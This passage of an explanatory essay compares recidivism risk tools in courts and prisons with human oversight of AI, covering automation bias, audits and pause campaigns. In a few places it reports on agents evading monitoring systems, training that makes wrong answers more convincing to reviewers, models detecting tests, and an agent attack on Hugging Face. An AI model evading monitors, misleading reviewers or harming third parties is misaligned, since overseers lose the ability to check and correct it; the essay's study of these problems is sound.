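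The published version of the study, by Stevenson and Doleac (2024), still concludes that the tool did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration. A newer study of more than 50,000 convictions sounds more favourable. According to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, Virginia judges who used the scores imposed markedly less jail time on low-risk people but still appeared to discriminate against Black offenders. The two studies are more compatible than their headlines suggest. Stevenson and Doleac also found that people with low scores received shorter sentences, while people with high scores received longer ones. They also found that the racial gap grew in the courts that responded most to the tool, partly because judges were more lenient with white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same high score.

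### A randomised trial in Dane County

Kentucky and Virginia introduced their tools statewide all at once, so researchers had to estimate what would have happened without them. Dane County, Wisconsin, agreed to an experiment in which random assignment determined whether the court commissioner at a first hearing saw the defendant's results from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the nine-factor tool. The experiment ran from mid-2017 until the end of 2019. A second formula combined the PSA results with the county's own policies and recommended either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets a defendant leave without paying.

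The Associated Press (2019) reported on one such hearing. The defendant had three pending misdemeanour cases, one of them for a fight with his fiancée, and had missed a court date. Commissioner Brian Asmus called it a close call, then said he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment" and released him. Ideally, judges would use scores this way, to decide cases in which the other evidence is evenly balanced.

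The table shows how often this happened in the trial's interim data, calculated from counts in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024).

| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hearings | 943 | 948 |
| Decision differed from the recommendation | 30% | 24% |
| Cash bail when the formula recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail when the formula recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
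| Cash bail overall | 25% | 26% |

As in Virginia, the recommendations changed who got the harsher decision but barely changed how many people did. To find out whether the new decisions were better, the researchers had to deal with the usual problem of missing outcomes, in this case for people given cash bail. Random assignment offers a way around this problem.

In an invented example, each half of the trial has 1,000 defendants. Without the score, the court gives signature bonds to 750 people, of whom 200 offend and 550 do not. With the score, it gives them to 740, of whom 180 offend and 560 do not. The number in each half who would behave well on a signature bond, K, is unknown, but random assignment makes it about the same in both halves. The court therefore imposes cash bail needlessly on K − 550 people without the score and K − 560 with it, which is ten fewer whatever K is. It also gives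 signature bonds to 20 fewer people who offend, so the score would prevent 30 mistakes in total.

In the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in the judge's decisions. They also estimated that following the formula every time would generally have produced worse results than the judge did, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it. A large language model also did worse than the judge. The formula's result depends on the county's cut-offs as well as the PSA's predictions, since a more lenient county could have attached milder recommendations to the same scores.

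The final results support the same conclusion. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, commissioners gave signature bonds to 45 percent when they saw the score and 58 percent when they did not. Across the trial, 28 percent of defendants whose scores were available committed a new offence before their case ended, compared with 27 percent of the others. Missed court dates, violent offences, days in jail and racial disparities did not differ significantly either.

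Danser and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The first is that the PSA may have predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than people with low scores. The second is that bail decisions may have had little effect on how most defendants behaved. The researchers estimate that the decision changed the behaviour of only about 5 percent of defendants. If that is right, even a perfect score could have improved the outcome in at most one case in twenty. Commissioners also heard cases both with and without scores, so they may have carried habits learned from the scores into the hearings without them, which would make the measured effect too small.

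*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an early analysis, found tentative evidence that the scores made decisions more lenient for women at every level of risk and stricter for men with high scores. The PSA does not use sex as an input, so if the pattern is real, it came from how the court interpreted the scores, and testing the formula alone would not have revealed it.

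### Racial gaps and overrides

*Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, by Bahl, Topaz and colleagues, compared more than ten thousand court records from before and after Broward County adopted COMPAS. People with low scores became much less likely to be sentenced to confinement, and people with high scores much more likely. Confinement fell overall for both Black and white defendants, but it fell more for white defendants, which widened the racial gap.

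ProPublica's data show how this can happen. COMPAS put 59 percent of Black defendants and 35 percent of white defendants in the higher-risk group. Suppose judges confined 50 percent of Black defendants and 40 percent of white defendants before the tool arrived. Afterwards, they confined 65 percent of people labelled higher-risk and 10 percent of the rest, regardless of race. Confinement rates would fall to 42 percent for Black defendants and 29 percent for white defendants, but the gap would grow from 10 points to 13. Bahl and colleagues' comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because other things may have changed in Broward County at the same time.

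Broward's experience seems atypical. Lawson and colleagues (2024) reviewed 21 articles on 13 tools. Ten articles found that adopting a tool neither created nor worsened disparities, and eight found that it reduced them. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) found smaller racial gaps in detention where judges followed recommendations more often, with no difference in reoffending. The results suggest reluctant judges could safely release more people by following the advice. In Dane County, by contrast, following every recommendation would have meant more cash bail. Because the advice differs from place to place, it makes little sense to urge judges everywhere to trust their tool more.

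Judges also don't reliably know when to distrust an algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges who overrode one. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10 percent beat it on both accuracy and fairness. These successful judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's U) and to react less to dramatic events (their ε). Courts could learn a good deal from them, but would first have to measure each judge's overrides separately, which few courts do.

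### Louisiana's parole score and an unused predictor

In Louisiana, a risk score rather than a person decides who can seek parole. ProPublica reported in 2025 that under a law in force since August 2024, only prisoners whom the state's TIGER formula rates as low risk can go before the parole board. The formula uses facts prisoners cannot change, such as work history and age at first arrest, and gives no credit for what they have done in prison. A nearly blind 70-year-old lost his chance of a hearing because his score put him at moderate risk. The state originally used TIGER to help match prisoners to rehabilitation programmes.

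An automatic bar at least makes the score's effect predictable. But every false positive now denies a prisoner a hearing, where a board member could have noticed that a blind 70-year-old man is unlikely to commit burglary. The law also makes the choice of cut-off, which used to be office policy, decisive for anyone who scores above it.

Public defenders, at the other extreme, made little use of the predictions they were offered. In *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms* (2026), Abrams, Collopy and colleagues, including Stevenson, gave defenders software that predicted the sentence a client would receive, which could help the client decide whether to accept a plea deal. The defenders had said they were keen to have it, and in tests it predicted sentences better than they did. But they used it so little that the researchers could not measure its effect on sentencing.

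Interviews suggested several reasons. Lawyers did not want to change how they worked for an uncertain benefit, and some distrusted software that lacked facts they knew, even though it was more accurate without them. Ethical questions about the software's design also put some off. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges' resistance to a risk tool, cites this kind of neglect as a practical reason not to buy such tools, which take a lot of resources and have not shown benefits in real courts.

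### People checking AI

Plans for using advanced AI safely often rely on a person who reviews the system's output and can stop it. Judges who were given recidivism scores offer some evidence about how such reviewers behave. They mostly gave the scores too little weight to change outcomes, whereas the more common worry with language models is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong.

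A 2025 trial in Pakistan measured this bias in 44 physicians who had each taken 20 hours of training in using AI. They diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. Half the physicians received sound advice, and the other half received advice with errors that the researchers had planted in three of the six cases. Diagnostic scores averaged 85 percent with the sound advice and 73 percent with the flawed advice. The physicians were working in their own field, had time to think and were free to disagree with the model. The expert analysts who accepted whichever outcome measure their AI agent favoured seem no less vulnerable.

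Part of the difference between judges and people supervising AI comes from the order in which they work. A judge has to decide every case and can form an opinion from the file and the hearing before looking at a score. Even untrained people can predict recidivism nearly as well as COMPAS. Someone who receives a finished diagnosis or computer program from an AI starts with the machine's answer and has to look for reasons to reject it. Judges also answer publicly for their decisions, and many had years of practice before they were given scores.

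More disagreement would not necessarily help. For yes-or-no decisions:

final accuracy = AI's accuracy + share of cases rightly overridden − share wrongly overridden

Suppose an AI system gets 80 of 100 cases right, and a reviewer correctly reverses 12 of its decisions and wrongly reverses 8. The result is 84 right. If a better system gets 95 right, a reviewer who catches 4 of its 5 mistakes but still wrongly reverses 8 decisions lowers the total to 91. A 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, led by Michelle Vaccaro at MIT, found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve results when people were better than the AI and to worsen them when the AI was better, as happened with the judges Angelova and colleagues studied.

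### Volume, speed and work beyond the reviewer

A bail court hears a limited number of cases a day. A coding agent can propose hundreds of actions in the same time, and its user may have to approve each one. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent approved 93 percent of such requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users were careless, but it also doesn't show how often they thought about a request before approving it.

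Supervising an AI is especially hard when harmful actions are rare. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is harmful, and that a diligent reviewer catches 90 percent of harmful actions and wrongly stops 2 percent of safe ones. For every 1,000 actions, the reviewer makes about 21 stops, of which 20 are false alarms. A reviewer who learns that 95 percent of their stops were mistaken will probably stop fewer actions, and nothing will seem to go wrong for a long time.

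Anthropic's data suggest that people supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users let the agent run without approving each step in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent. They relied less on approving each action and more on watching for trouble. This is a sensible use of limited attention when mistakes are reversible, but a poor way to guard against an action that does its damage in a second, such as deleting a shared file.

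Extra scrutiny also takes time that many organisations lack. *AI to Advance Criminal Justice Reform* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) makes this point about New York City, where reforms give overworked public servants the additional job of examining what happens more closely. A rule that a person must review every AI decision adds the same kind of burden. Unless somebody pays for the extra hours, reviewers are likely to sign off without checking much. The cautions that Wisconsin attached to COMPAS reports have a similar weakness, since a judge can read them in a minute but could need hours to act on them.

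People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In 2025 METR, an evaluation organisation, had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks on software they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. They took 19 percent longer with AI but believed it had made them 20 percent faster. They spent some of the extra time reading and correcting the AI's code, and accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions. Those tools are now old, and the slowdown probably no longer holds. The mistaken belief is more worrying, because a company that asks its staff whether review is working may get an answer that is just as confident and wrong.

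Reviewers cannot judge some work without help. In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained language models on human approval and then gave people three to ten minutes to check the models' answers. The training barely improved the models' performance on the tasks but made their answers more convincing. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and by 18 points for programming problems. Because the training rewarded approval, it did not penalize errors that reviewers could not spot.

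A judge's habit of trusting a risk score such as COMPAS could not change the formula, so it never made the score more persuasive. But the blind spots of people reviewing a language model can shape its next version.

Relying on AI may also weaken the skill needed to review its work. In a 2025 study, Polish doctors who were used to having AI during colonoscopies found precancerous growths in 22.4 percent of patients when they worked without it, compared with 28.4 percent before the AI was introduced. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so something else may explain part of the drop.

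### Using AI to check AI

A more hopeful view is that AI can help people check AI. A reviewer who cannot find a bug in a long program may still recognise it when someone points to the line. In 2024 OpenAI trained a model to criticise code, and people who used it wrote better reviews than people without it about 60 percent of the time. The model invented more problems when it worked alone than when it worked with a person, so the human reviewers still contributed.

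Debate uses the same idea. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, each with a reason to expose the other's errors, and a person decides between them. In a 2024 experiment led by Akbir Khan, people answered questions about stories they had not read. Only the AI debaters could see the text, and software confirmed which of their quotations were genuine. People chose correctly 88 percent of the time after a debate, against 60 percent with no help. That gain depended on having a passage that could settle the argument, which does not exist for a forecast of someone's conduct two years from now.

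In *AgenticSimLaw*, Chun, Elkins and Lee (2026) tried debate on that kind of forecast. One language model acted as prosecutor, another as defence lawyer and a third as judge, and they argued over whether a young person would be arrested again within three years. Most of the models were small, and the benefits of debate were modest. The most accurate model was right 76 percent of the time, while predicting no arrest for everyone would have been right about 72 percent of the time. The debates left a full transcript for a person to inspect, but the models' stated confidence had no relation to whether they were correct, so a supervisor who checked only the low-confidence cases would have been no more likely to find errors than one who checked cases at random.

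An AI checker helps more when its mistakes differ from those of the system it checks. If one system errs in 10 percent of cases and a second misses a fifth of those errors at random, only 2 percent of cases end with an undetected error. If the second system learned from the same data and makes the same mistakes, nearly all the errors could get through, and its approval could falsely reassure the people supervising.

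Companies can plant errors and count how many their reviewers catch, with and without AI help. Airports have long tested baggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-ray display. A realistic error in an AI agent's work is harder to plant than a gun in a picture of a suitcase, particularly if it has to be one the company's own experts would miss.

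## Audits, moratoria and law

A company that plants errors to test its reviewers is still checking itself. The hardest test of COMPAS came from reporters who were independent of Northpointe and Broward County and did not need Northpointe's permission. Outsiders who audit the developers of AI agents, however, can examine only what those developers agree to share or are legally required to disclose.

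### Public records in Florida

Northpointe could keep its formula secret but not its scores, because the Broward County Sheriff's Office held the scores and Florida's open-records law covers documents that public agencies hold. ProPublica got two years of scores from the sheriff's office, along with jail records and each defendant's race as the office had recorded it. The outcomes were already public, so the reporters downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and prison records from the state. They matched these to the scores using the same method as a 2010 Florida State University study of COMPAS in Broward.

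ProPublica published its combined data and code, so its opponents could rerun the analysis. Northpointe used the same counts to defend its scores, Rudin and colleagues used the data to reconstruct the effect of age, and Barenstein used it to find a mistake ProPublica had made. By April 2019 the dataset had 154 academic citations, according to the Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*.

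The reporters still saw very little of COMPAS itself. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) describes a common scale of access for auditors. An auditor with black-box access can enter any input and see the output, and one with white-box access can also read and alter the model. ProPublica had less than black-box access, since it could not enter an invented defendant into COMPAS and see the score. The paper blames such limits for much of the dispute over ProPublica's methods. This is partly right, since fuller access would have settled how the formula treated age, but not which error rates a court should equalise.

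The amount of data also mattered. ProPublica found a gap of 21 percentage points between Black and white false positive rates. Its data included 3,283 people who did not reoffend, so the margin of error is about 3 points. With 50 people of each race who did not reoffend, the margin would be about 18 points, and the true gap could be anywhere from 3 to 40 points.

Privacy protections can undermine an audit too. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of a recidivism model and found that common ways of trimming and anonymising individual records can make estimates of unfairness much less reliable. ProPublica avoided this problem by working with names, but it also released them, so anyone can look up how COMPAS rated a particular person in 2013. The Partnership on AI wanted governments to publish such data without identifying details and to limit researchers' use of it by contract.

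### The Partnership on AI's ten requirements

A California law prompted the Partnership's report. Senate Bill 10, passed in 2018, would have ended money bail and required courts to use risk tools in its place. The bail bond industry funded a ballot measure against it, and voters rejected the law in 2020 before it took effect. By then the Partnership had published ten requirements for any such tool:

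| Kind | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, validity and bias | 1. Training data must measure the intended variables. 2. Developers must measure and reduce bias. 3. A tool must not merge separate predictions into one. |
| Use by people | 4. Users must be able to interpret predictions easily. 5. Tools should show how uncertain each prediction is. 6. Users must attend training. |
| Governance | 7. Policymakers must make sure the tool reflects public policy goals. 8. Designs and training data must be open to review. 9. Agencies must keep records that let people challenge a score. 10. Jurisdictions must evaluate, monitor and audit tools in use. |

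The requirement about training data is the hardest to meet. The Partnership wanted developers to correct arrest records with a second source, such as the National Crime Victimization Survey, in which people describe crimes against them whether or not they told the police. Victims did not report 52 percent of violent crimes between 2006 and 2010. The survey can help estimate how far arrests misrepresent different groups, at least for crimes in which the victim saw the offender, but it cannot show whether a particular defendant reoffended. Developers would also need a way to check that the correction had worked, and the Partnership knew of no tool built with such methods.

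Other requirements address more ordinary failures. A judge may assume that the top level of a five-point scale means a risk of 80 to 100 percent, but only 35 percent of people at the top level of one pretrial tool missed court or were arrested again before trial. A predicted risk of 60 percent is also hard to use without knowing whether the margin of uncertainty runs from 55 to 65 percent or from 30 to 90. Court clerks sometimes change the inputs to get the score they think a defendant deserves, which researchers call "criteria tinkering". The Partnership therefore asked for a permanent record of the inputs that defendants and their lawyers could inspect.

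The Partnership on AI proposed an independent audit body that would include judges, prosecutors, public defenders, statisticians and people who had been in prison. Auditors would need better records than most courts keep. When some of the Partnership's members tried to predict the effects of California's law, they could not find adequate data on the people the state was already holding before trial.

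The Partnership did not believe that any existing tool would meet proper standards on all ten points. Many of its members also feared that governments would write standards easy to meet. Arnold Ventures, which developed the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), nevertheless welcomed the requirements. In its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI's Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019), it pointed out that it had published the PSA's factors and formula. Publishing them meets part of the openness requirement, which also covers training data.

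### Four standards of comparison

People who agreed about a tool's faults could still disagree about whether to use it, because they compared it with different things. The Partnership listed four possible baselines:

- absolute fairness, which no institution is likely to achieve
- the fairest result possible with the available data
- current practice, including judges who decide without a tool
- other reforms that could achieve the same aims

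Whether a risk tool is a good choice depends on what it is compared with. Suppose judges in a county detain 100 defendants by instinct, which prevents 20 missed court dates. Choosing the 100 with a risk tool would prevent 30, so the tool is clearly better than current practice. But it is a poor choice if the county could also prevent 30 by texting every defendant the day before court, without jailing anyone.

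The Partnership accepted that officials required by law to buy a tool could compare it with current practice. Its members widely thought it was more fundamentally correct to compare a tool with other reforms, and the Partnership urged legislatures to do so whenever they could. A more accurate tool can still be a worse choice than another reform, which is why the later arguments about accuracy changed few minds.

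### Campaigns against the tools

In July 2018, more than 100 organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, opposed replacing money bail with risk tools. They argued that biased policing makes Black and brown people look riskier in the data, and that courts could release far more people without any prediction. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *More than 100 Civil Rights, Digital Justice, and Community-Based Organizations Raise Concerns* quotes the Brooklyn Community Bail Fund on New York City's tool. The tool rated 88 percent of the fund's clients a moderate to high flight risk and did not recommend their release, yet 95 percent of clients attended every court date.

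A judge who saw these figures would have good reason to doubt the tool's recommendation. But they do not prove that the tool ranked people badly. A tool can put people in the right order and still have a cut-off that is much too strict, and the fund may have chosen clients who were likely to return.

The Laura and John Arnold Foundation (2018), now Arnold Ventures, replied that its tool gave judges information they could ignore and did not decide who went to jail. It shared many of the groups' aims and agreed that fundamental reform needed more than a risk tool. The groups set conditions for places that kept the tools, so they stopped short of demanding immediate abolition.

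The criticism soon spread to researchers and to people who had promoted the tools. Twenty-seven researchers from universities including MIT, Harvard and Princeton signed a statement against using the tools to lower jail populations, according to Barabas, Dinakar and Doyle in *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns*. In February 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute, a non-profit that had encouraged courts to adopt the tools, withdrew its support. "We made a mistake," it wrote in its *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (2020). Some places that followed its advice had released many more people, but many had not, and racial disparities persisted in both groups.

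The Pretrial Justice Institute had always opposed using the tools to detain people. It now also opposed using them to set conditions of release, such as curfews, drug tests and electronic monitoring. It objected to the tools "regardless of their science, brand, or age", because all of them learn from records that reflect racism. In a later report, *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessments*, it added that the tools do not predict behaviour accurately, an objection that is much easier to test than the first.

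### The case for keeping them

*The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, 2021) answered the institute. Sarah Desmarais had co-written the 2013 review that found little independent evidence about American tools. By 2021 she and her co-authors thought the evidence was good enough to defend the tools.

Defenders of risk assessment tools mainly argue that judges will predict risk with or without a tool. American jails book more than 10 million people a year, and a judge usually has a few minutes to decide on each release. State laws often require the judge to consider the charge, the person's record and any missed court dates. A judge who reads those facts without a formula uses the same biased records and gives each fact a weight that nobody can see. Officials can correct a formula more easily than they can correct hundreds of judges.

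Desmarais and colleagues also point out that studies of the tools have helped defendants by showing that released people are rarely arrested for violence. The rate is typically below 3 percent, a figure defence lawyers can cite. Their article grew out of an open letter signed by Cynthia Rudin and Sandra Mayson, among others. Rudin had led criticism of COMPAS's secrecy, and Mayson had written that race-neutral prediction was impossible, so people could hold either view and still prefer a published formula to a judge's instinct.

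The case is weaker on jail numbers. Desmarais and colleagues cite several studies in which detention fell where courts used the tools, and argue that it would have fallen elsewhere if judges had followed the advice, though Dane County was an exception. Their argument for requiring a comparison group is stronger. A racial gap in a county that uses a risk tool may have been just as large before the tool was introduced, so the gap alone does not show that the tool caused it. By the same standard, a fall in detention is not enough to show that the tool was responsible.

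Desmarais and colleagues also say that courts should stop using the tools if research confirms the critics' concerns and nobody can fix the problems. But they measure success against judges working without a tool, while the institute wants full hearings, help with getting to court, and citations instead of arrests. Evidence that a tool does better than a hurried judge does not show whether a county should fund those reforms instead.

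### Rules in Europe, Illinois and Washington

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans using AI systems to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction depends solely on profiling or on personality traits. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to judge or predict something about a person. The ban has applied since February 2025. It exempts systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime.

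The word "solely" probably permits most uses of a tool like COMPAS, because a judge also weighs the offence and the arguments in court. Louisiana's automatic bar on parole hearings would be much harder to defend under such a rule. Permitted tools for predicting reoffending are generally high-risk under the Act when police or prisons use them. Their developers must control the quality of training data, keep technical records, test for accuracy and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

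These rules cover much of what the Partnership on AI asked for, but they give the public less to examine. Developers check their own compliance for most high-risk systems, including those used by prisons. Law enforcement agencies register their systems in a part of the EU database that is closed to the public. Regulators can demand the documents, but a reporter would learn less about Catalonia's prison tool from the register than ProPublica learned from a Florida sheriff.

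American rules for advanced AI rely more on auditors. Illinois passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. The audits begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The White House set an earlier deadline under a voluntary agreement. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

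Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that, on 31 January 2027. The first auditors may therefore start work before anyone has settled what they should check. Zaccour and colleagues also distinguish auditors a company hires from independent third parties. Even an honest and thorough hired auditor will want to keep the company as a client. The developer-run studies of risk tools had a similar weakness.

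### What auditors can see now

Unlike ProPublica, anyone with an account can audit a language model by entering invented cases and changing one fact at a time, and developers sometimes give outsiders far more access. In October 2026 METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which reports three weeks of testing by two researchers with deep access to the company's systems. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also discovered that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the tests began, which no outsider could have learned by questioning a chatbot.

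But the researchers needed OpenAI's consent, and the company could attach conditions to it. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI required its staff to approve the report before publication. Northpointe had no such power over ProPublica and could only reply after publication.

AI auditors also have less data on what happens to people. ProPublica had COMPAS scores for thousands of defendants and records of whether the police later arrested them. A comparable audit of a chatbot would need a large sample of real conversations, matched to what the users did next. Companies have the conversations, but nobody has a full record of what followed, and most users would object if either became public. An auditor may therefore understand a model's safeguards in detail without knowing how often the model gives harmful advice.

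Other people also can't easily repeat a private audit. Barenstein found ProPublica's mistake three years later because the data was still available. After a private audit, the researchers lose their access and the company replaces the model, so a mistake could easily go unnoticed.

Open-records laws still help when a public agency uses AI. A reporter cannot demand files from OpenAI, but may be able to get a city's contract with the company and the answers its model gave to city officials. A city can make this easier by keeping those answers in a form it can release. If the contract leaves them with the supplier, the city may have nothing to hand over.

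### Abolition and pause

People who want to stop advanced AI make a different kind of demand from opponents of risk scores. In March 2023 an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with large-scale risks, asked developers to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute's second statement, in 2025, called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. Prominent AI researchers were among the signatories of each. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development, as Reason described in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*.

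Opponents of risk scores mostly spoke for people whom courts were already scoring. They could point to defendants in jail and had alternatives ready. Supporters of a pause mainly fear a future disaster in which people lose control of a powerful system. Incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents make that fear more credible but do not show how likely a disaster is.

The two campaigns would also accept different evidence. Some of the civil rights groups asked for proof that the tools increased releases and reduced racial disparities. A court can test this by giving judges scores in randomly chosen cases, as Dane County did. The 2025 statement called for a ban on superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it was safe and controllable. No comparable randomised trial is possible for superintelligence. Researchers can test individual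 safeguards, but the results are less reliable when models can detect the test, and a determined critic could always withhold agreement.

That is a fair objection to the statement's standard, but the harm a mistake could do partly justifies the standard. A county that abandons a good bail tool can bring it back next year, whereas people may not be able to switch off a system that has escaped their control. A long pause also has drawbacks, including any medical advances it delays. Its supporters can answer with the Partnership on AI's preferred comparison and ask whether narrower systems could provide most of those advances with less danger.

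A county that drops its risk tool changes all its bail decisions, whatever other counties do, but an AI company that stops development on its own can be overtaken by its rivals. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days. Most advocates of a pause therefore want governments to impose it on every company.

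### Michigan's prison pilot

On 1 December 2026 Michigan began testing a new system for assigning its roughly 32,000 prisoners to four main security levels. Prisoners at higher levels have less freedom of movement and often less access to job training and college courses. Michigan developed the system with Recidiviz, a non-profit technology organisation that works with criminal justice agencies in 19 states. According to WHMI's *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC*, the corrections department expects the system to predict violence about 30 percent more accurately, partly by using data as it arrives instead of waiting for scheduled reviews.

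*Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* (Cartwright, 2026) noted that the department's announcement did not explain how it calculated the 30 percent improvement, which could mean several things. Suppose the old system has an AUC of 0.65, so it ranks 65 percent of pairs correctly. If the AUC itself rises by 30 percent, it reaches 0.85, which would be extraordinary for a tool of this kind. If the new system makes 30 percent fewer ranking mistakes, its AUC is 0.76. If the old system's advantage over guessing grows by 30 percent, the new AUC is only 0.70.

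Even an improved system could leave most warnings wrong. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 prisoners, 50 will commit an assault, and the old system places 200 people at a high level, including 30 of those 50. A new system that also places 200 people at that level but catches 30 percent more of the assaulters would include 39. Of the 200 people under tighter restrictions, 161 would not have assaulted anyone, compared with 170 before.

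In December, Daily Press' *State launches new prisoner classification system, goal to reduce inmate violence* (2026) used the 30 percent figure differently, as the goal for cutting the risk of violence. Better prediction reduces violence only if staff move people to different levels and those moves prevent assaults. Virginia's judges changed many sentences after they received risk scores, with no detectable gain in public safety.

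Unlike Kentucky and Virginia, Michigan has chosen to test the system in selected men's prisons before wider use. But if the department only compares assaults before and after 1 December, it could credit the system with a fall that would have happened anyway. Tighter security can also hide a wrong prediction, as detention does for a bail tool. The department could learn more by choosing the pilot prisons at random and recording what the old system would have predicted for each prisoner.

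Cartwright lists other details missing from the announcement, including which facts the system uses, whether staff can override it and how the state will look for bias. It is also unclear how much of the system is AI, since Recidiviz describes its wider platform that way but the department's announcement does not. People asked nearly all these questions about COMPAS ten years ago. Michigan also had newer guidance available. In September, six weeks before Michigan's announcement, the Council on Criminal Justice, a policy organisation, published a worked example about AI classification tools in state prisons. Roberts (2026) introduces the example in *Critical Case Studies*.

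Michigan helped to develop its system, so it may have more influence over it than most buyers have over theirs. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studied what institutions can do when a supplier controls the model. It used 168,550 student records from an Ontario college to test six ways of making a dropout prediction system fairer without changing the model. The methods moved errors between groups without consistently reducing them, and two favoured groups that were already better off. Michigan could avoid relying on such methods if its agreement with Recidiviz lets it inspect and change the formula.

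Prisoners also need a way to correct their records. Hakim Crampton of Citizens for Prison Reform told Daily Press about a young man who was refused parole because the prison system had listed him as a gang member, although he had left the gang years earlier. After a new review the department removed the label, and he completed a programme and went home. A continuously updating system might have corrected the mistake sooner, or it might have kept repeating the old label.

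A reporter could request the new system's scores under Michigan's Freedom of Information Act, much as ProPublica did in Florida. The prisoners cannot, because the Act bars people serving a prison sentence from making requests.

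## How fairness research and alignment research grew apart and met

The questions about Michigan's prison system were routine by 2026 because algorithmic fairness researchers had spent ten years asking them. In the same decade, people who worried about advanced AI built a separate research community. The two groups have argued over which harms deserve attention, although they often work on similar problems.

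### From a workshop to a conference

Fairness researchers had begun to organise before ProPublica wrote about COMPAS. A workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning began in 2014 and led to a conference, now called FAccT, at New York University in February 2018. The organisers expected more than 450 people and accepted 17 papers. The prize-winning papers included a mathematical study of the trade-off between fairness and accuracy, and a case study, co-written by Chouldechova, of software that helps child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania assess reports of mistreatment.

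COMPAS gave fairness research, then a young field, its best-known example, and Barenstein credits ProPublica's work with helping to drive interest in the subject. The example also suited mathematically inclined researchers. The organisers of the ACM FAT conference wanted lawyers and social scientists to take part, but computer science dominated its early years. In 2020 they added separate tracks for law and the social sciences and a session for criticism of the field itself, according to an attendee's report, *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020* (2020).

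Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Four Years of FAccT*, examined 224 papers from the first four conferences. They found an outsized focus on machine learning and on quantitative fairness, which left less room for AI policy and governance. Jon Kleinberg, a co-author, had encouraged a good deal of that quantitative work with his impossibility proof. The team also sent a questionnaire to 918 people connected with the conference, and 60 replied. Of the 54 who described their politics, two-thirds chose "liberal" and none chose "conservative" or "libertarian". With so few replies, the survey is a poor guide to the whole group, but the imbalance could matter to researchers who want legislatures controlled by either party to act on their advice.

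### The Broward data as a test set

Researchers who invent a method for making predictions fairer need to test it on data about real people that includes their race or sex and an outcome to predict. ProPublica's Broward file met these requirements, was free to download, and had been the basis for a famous news story. By 2019 Barenstein thought it was perhaps the most widely used dataset in fairness research.

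The most thorough criticism of this habit was *It's COMPASlicated* (2021), by Bao, Zhou and colleagues, which objected to researchers using the file as a generic test without knowing how courts work. The team included computer scientists, a researcher at the American Civil Liberties Union, and Sarah Desmarais, who defended risk tools against the Pretrial Justice Institute in the same year.

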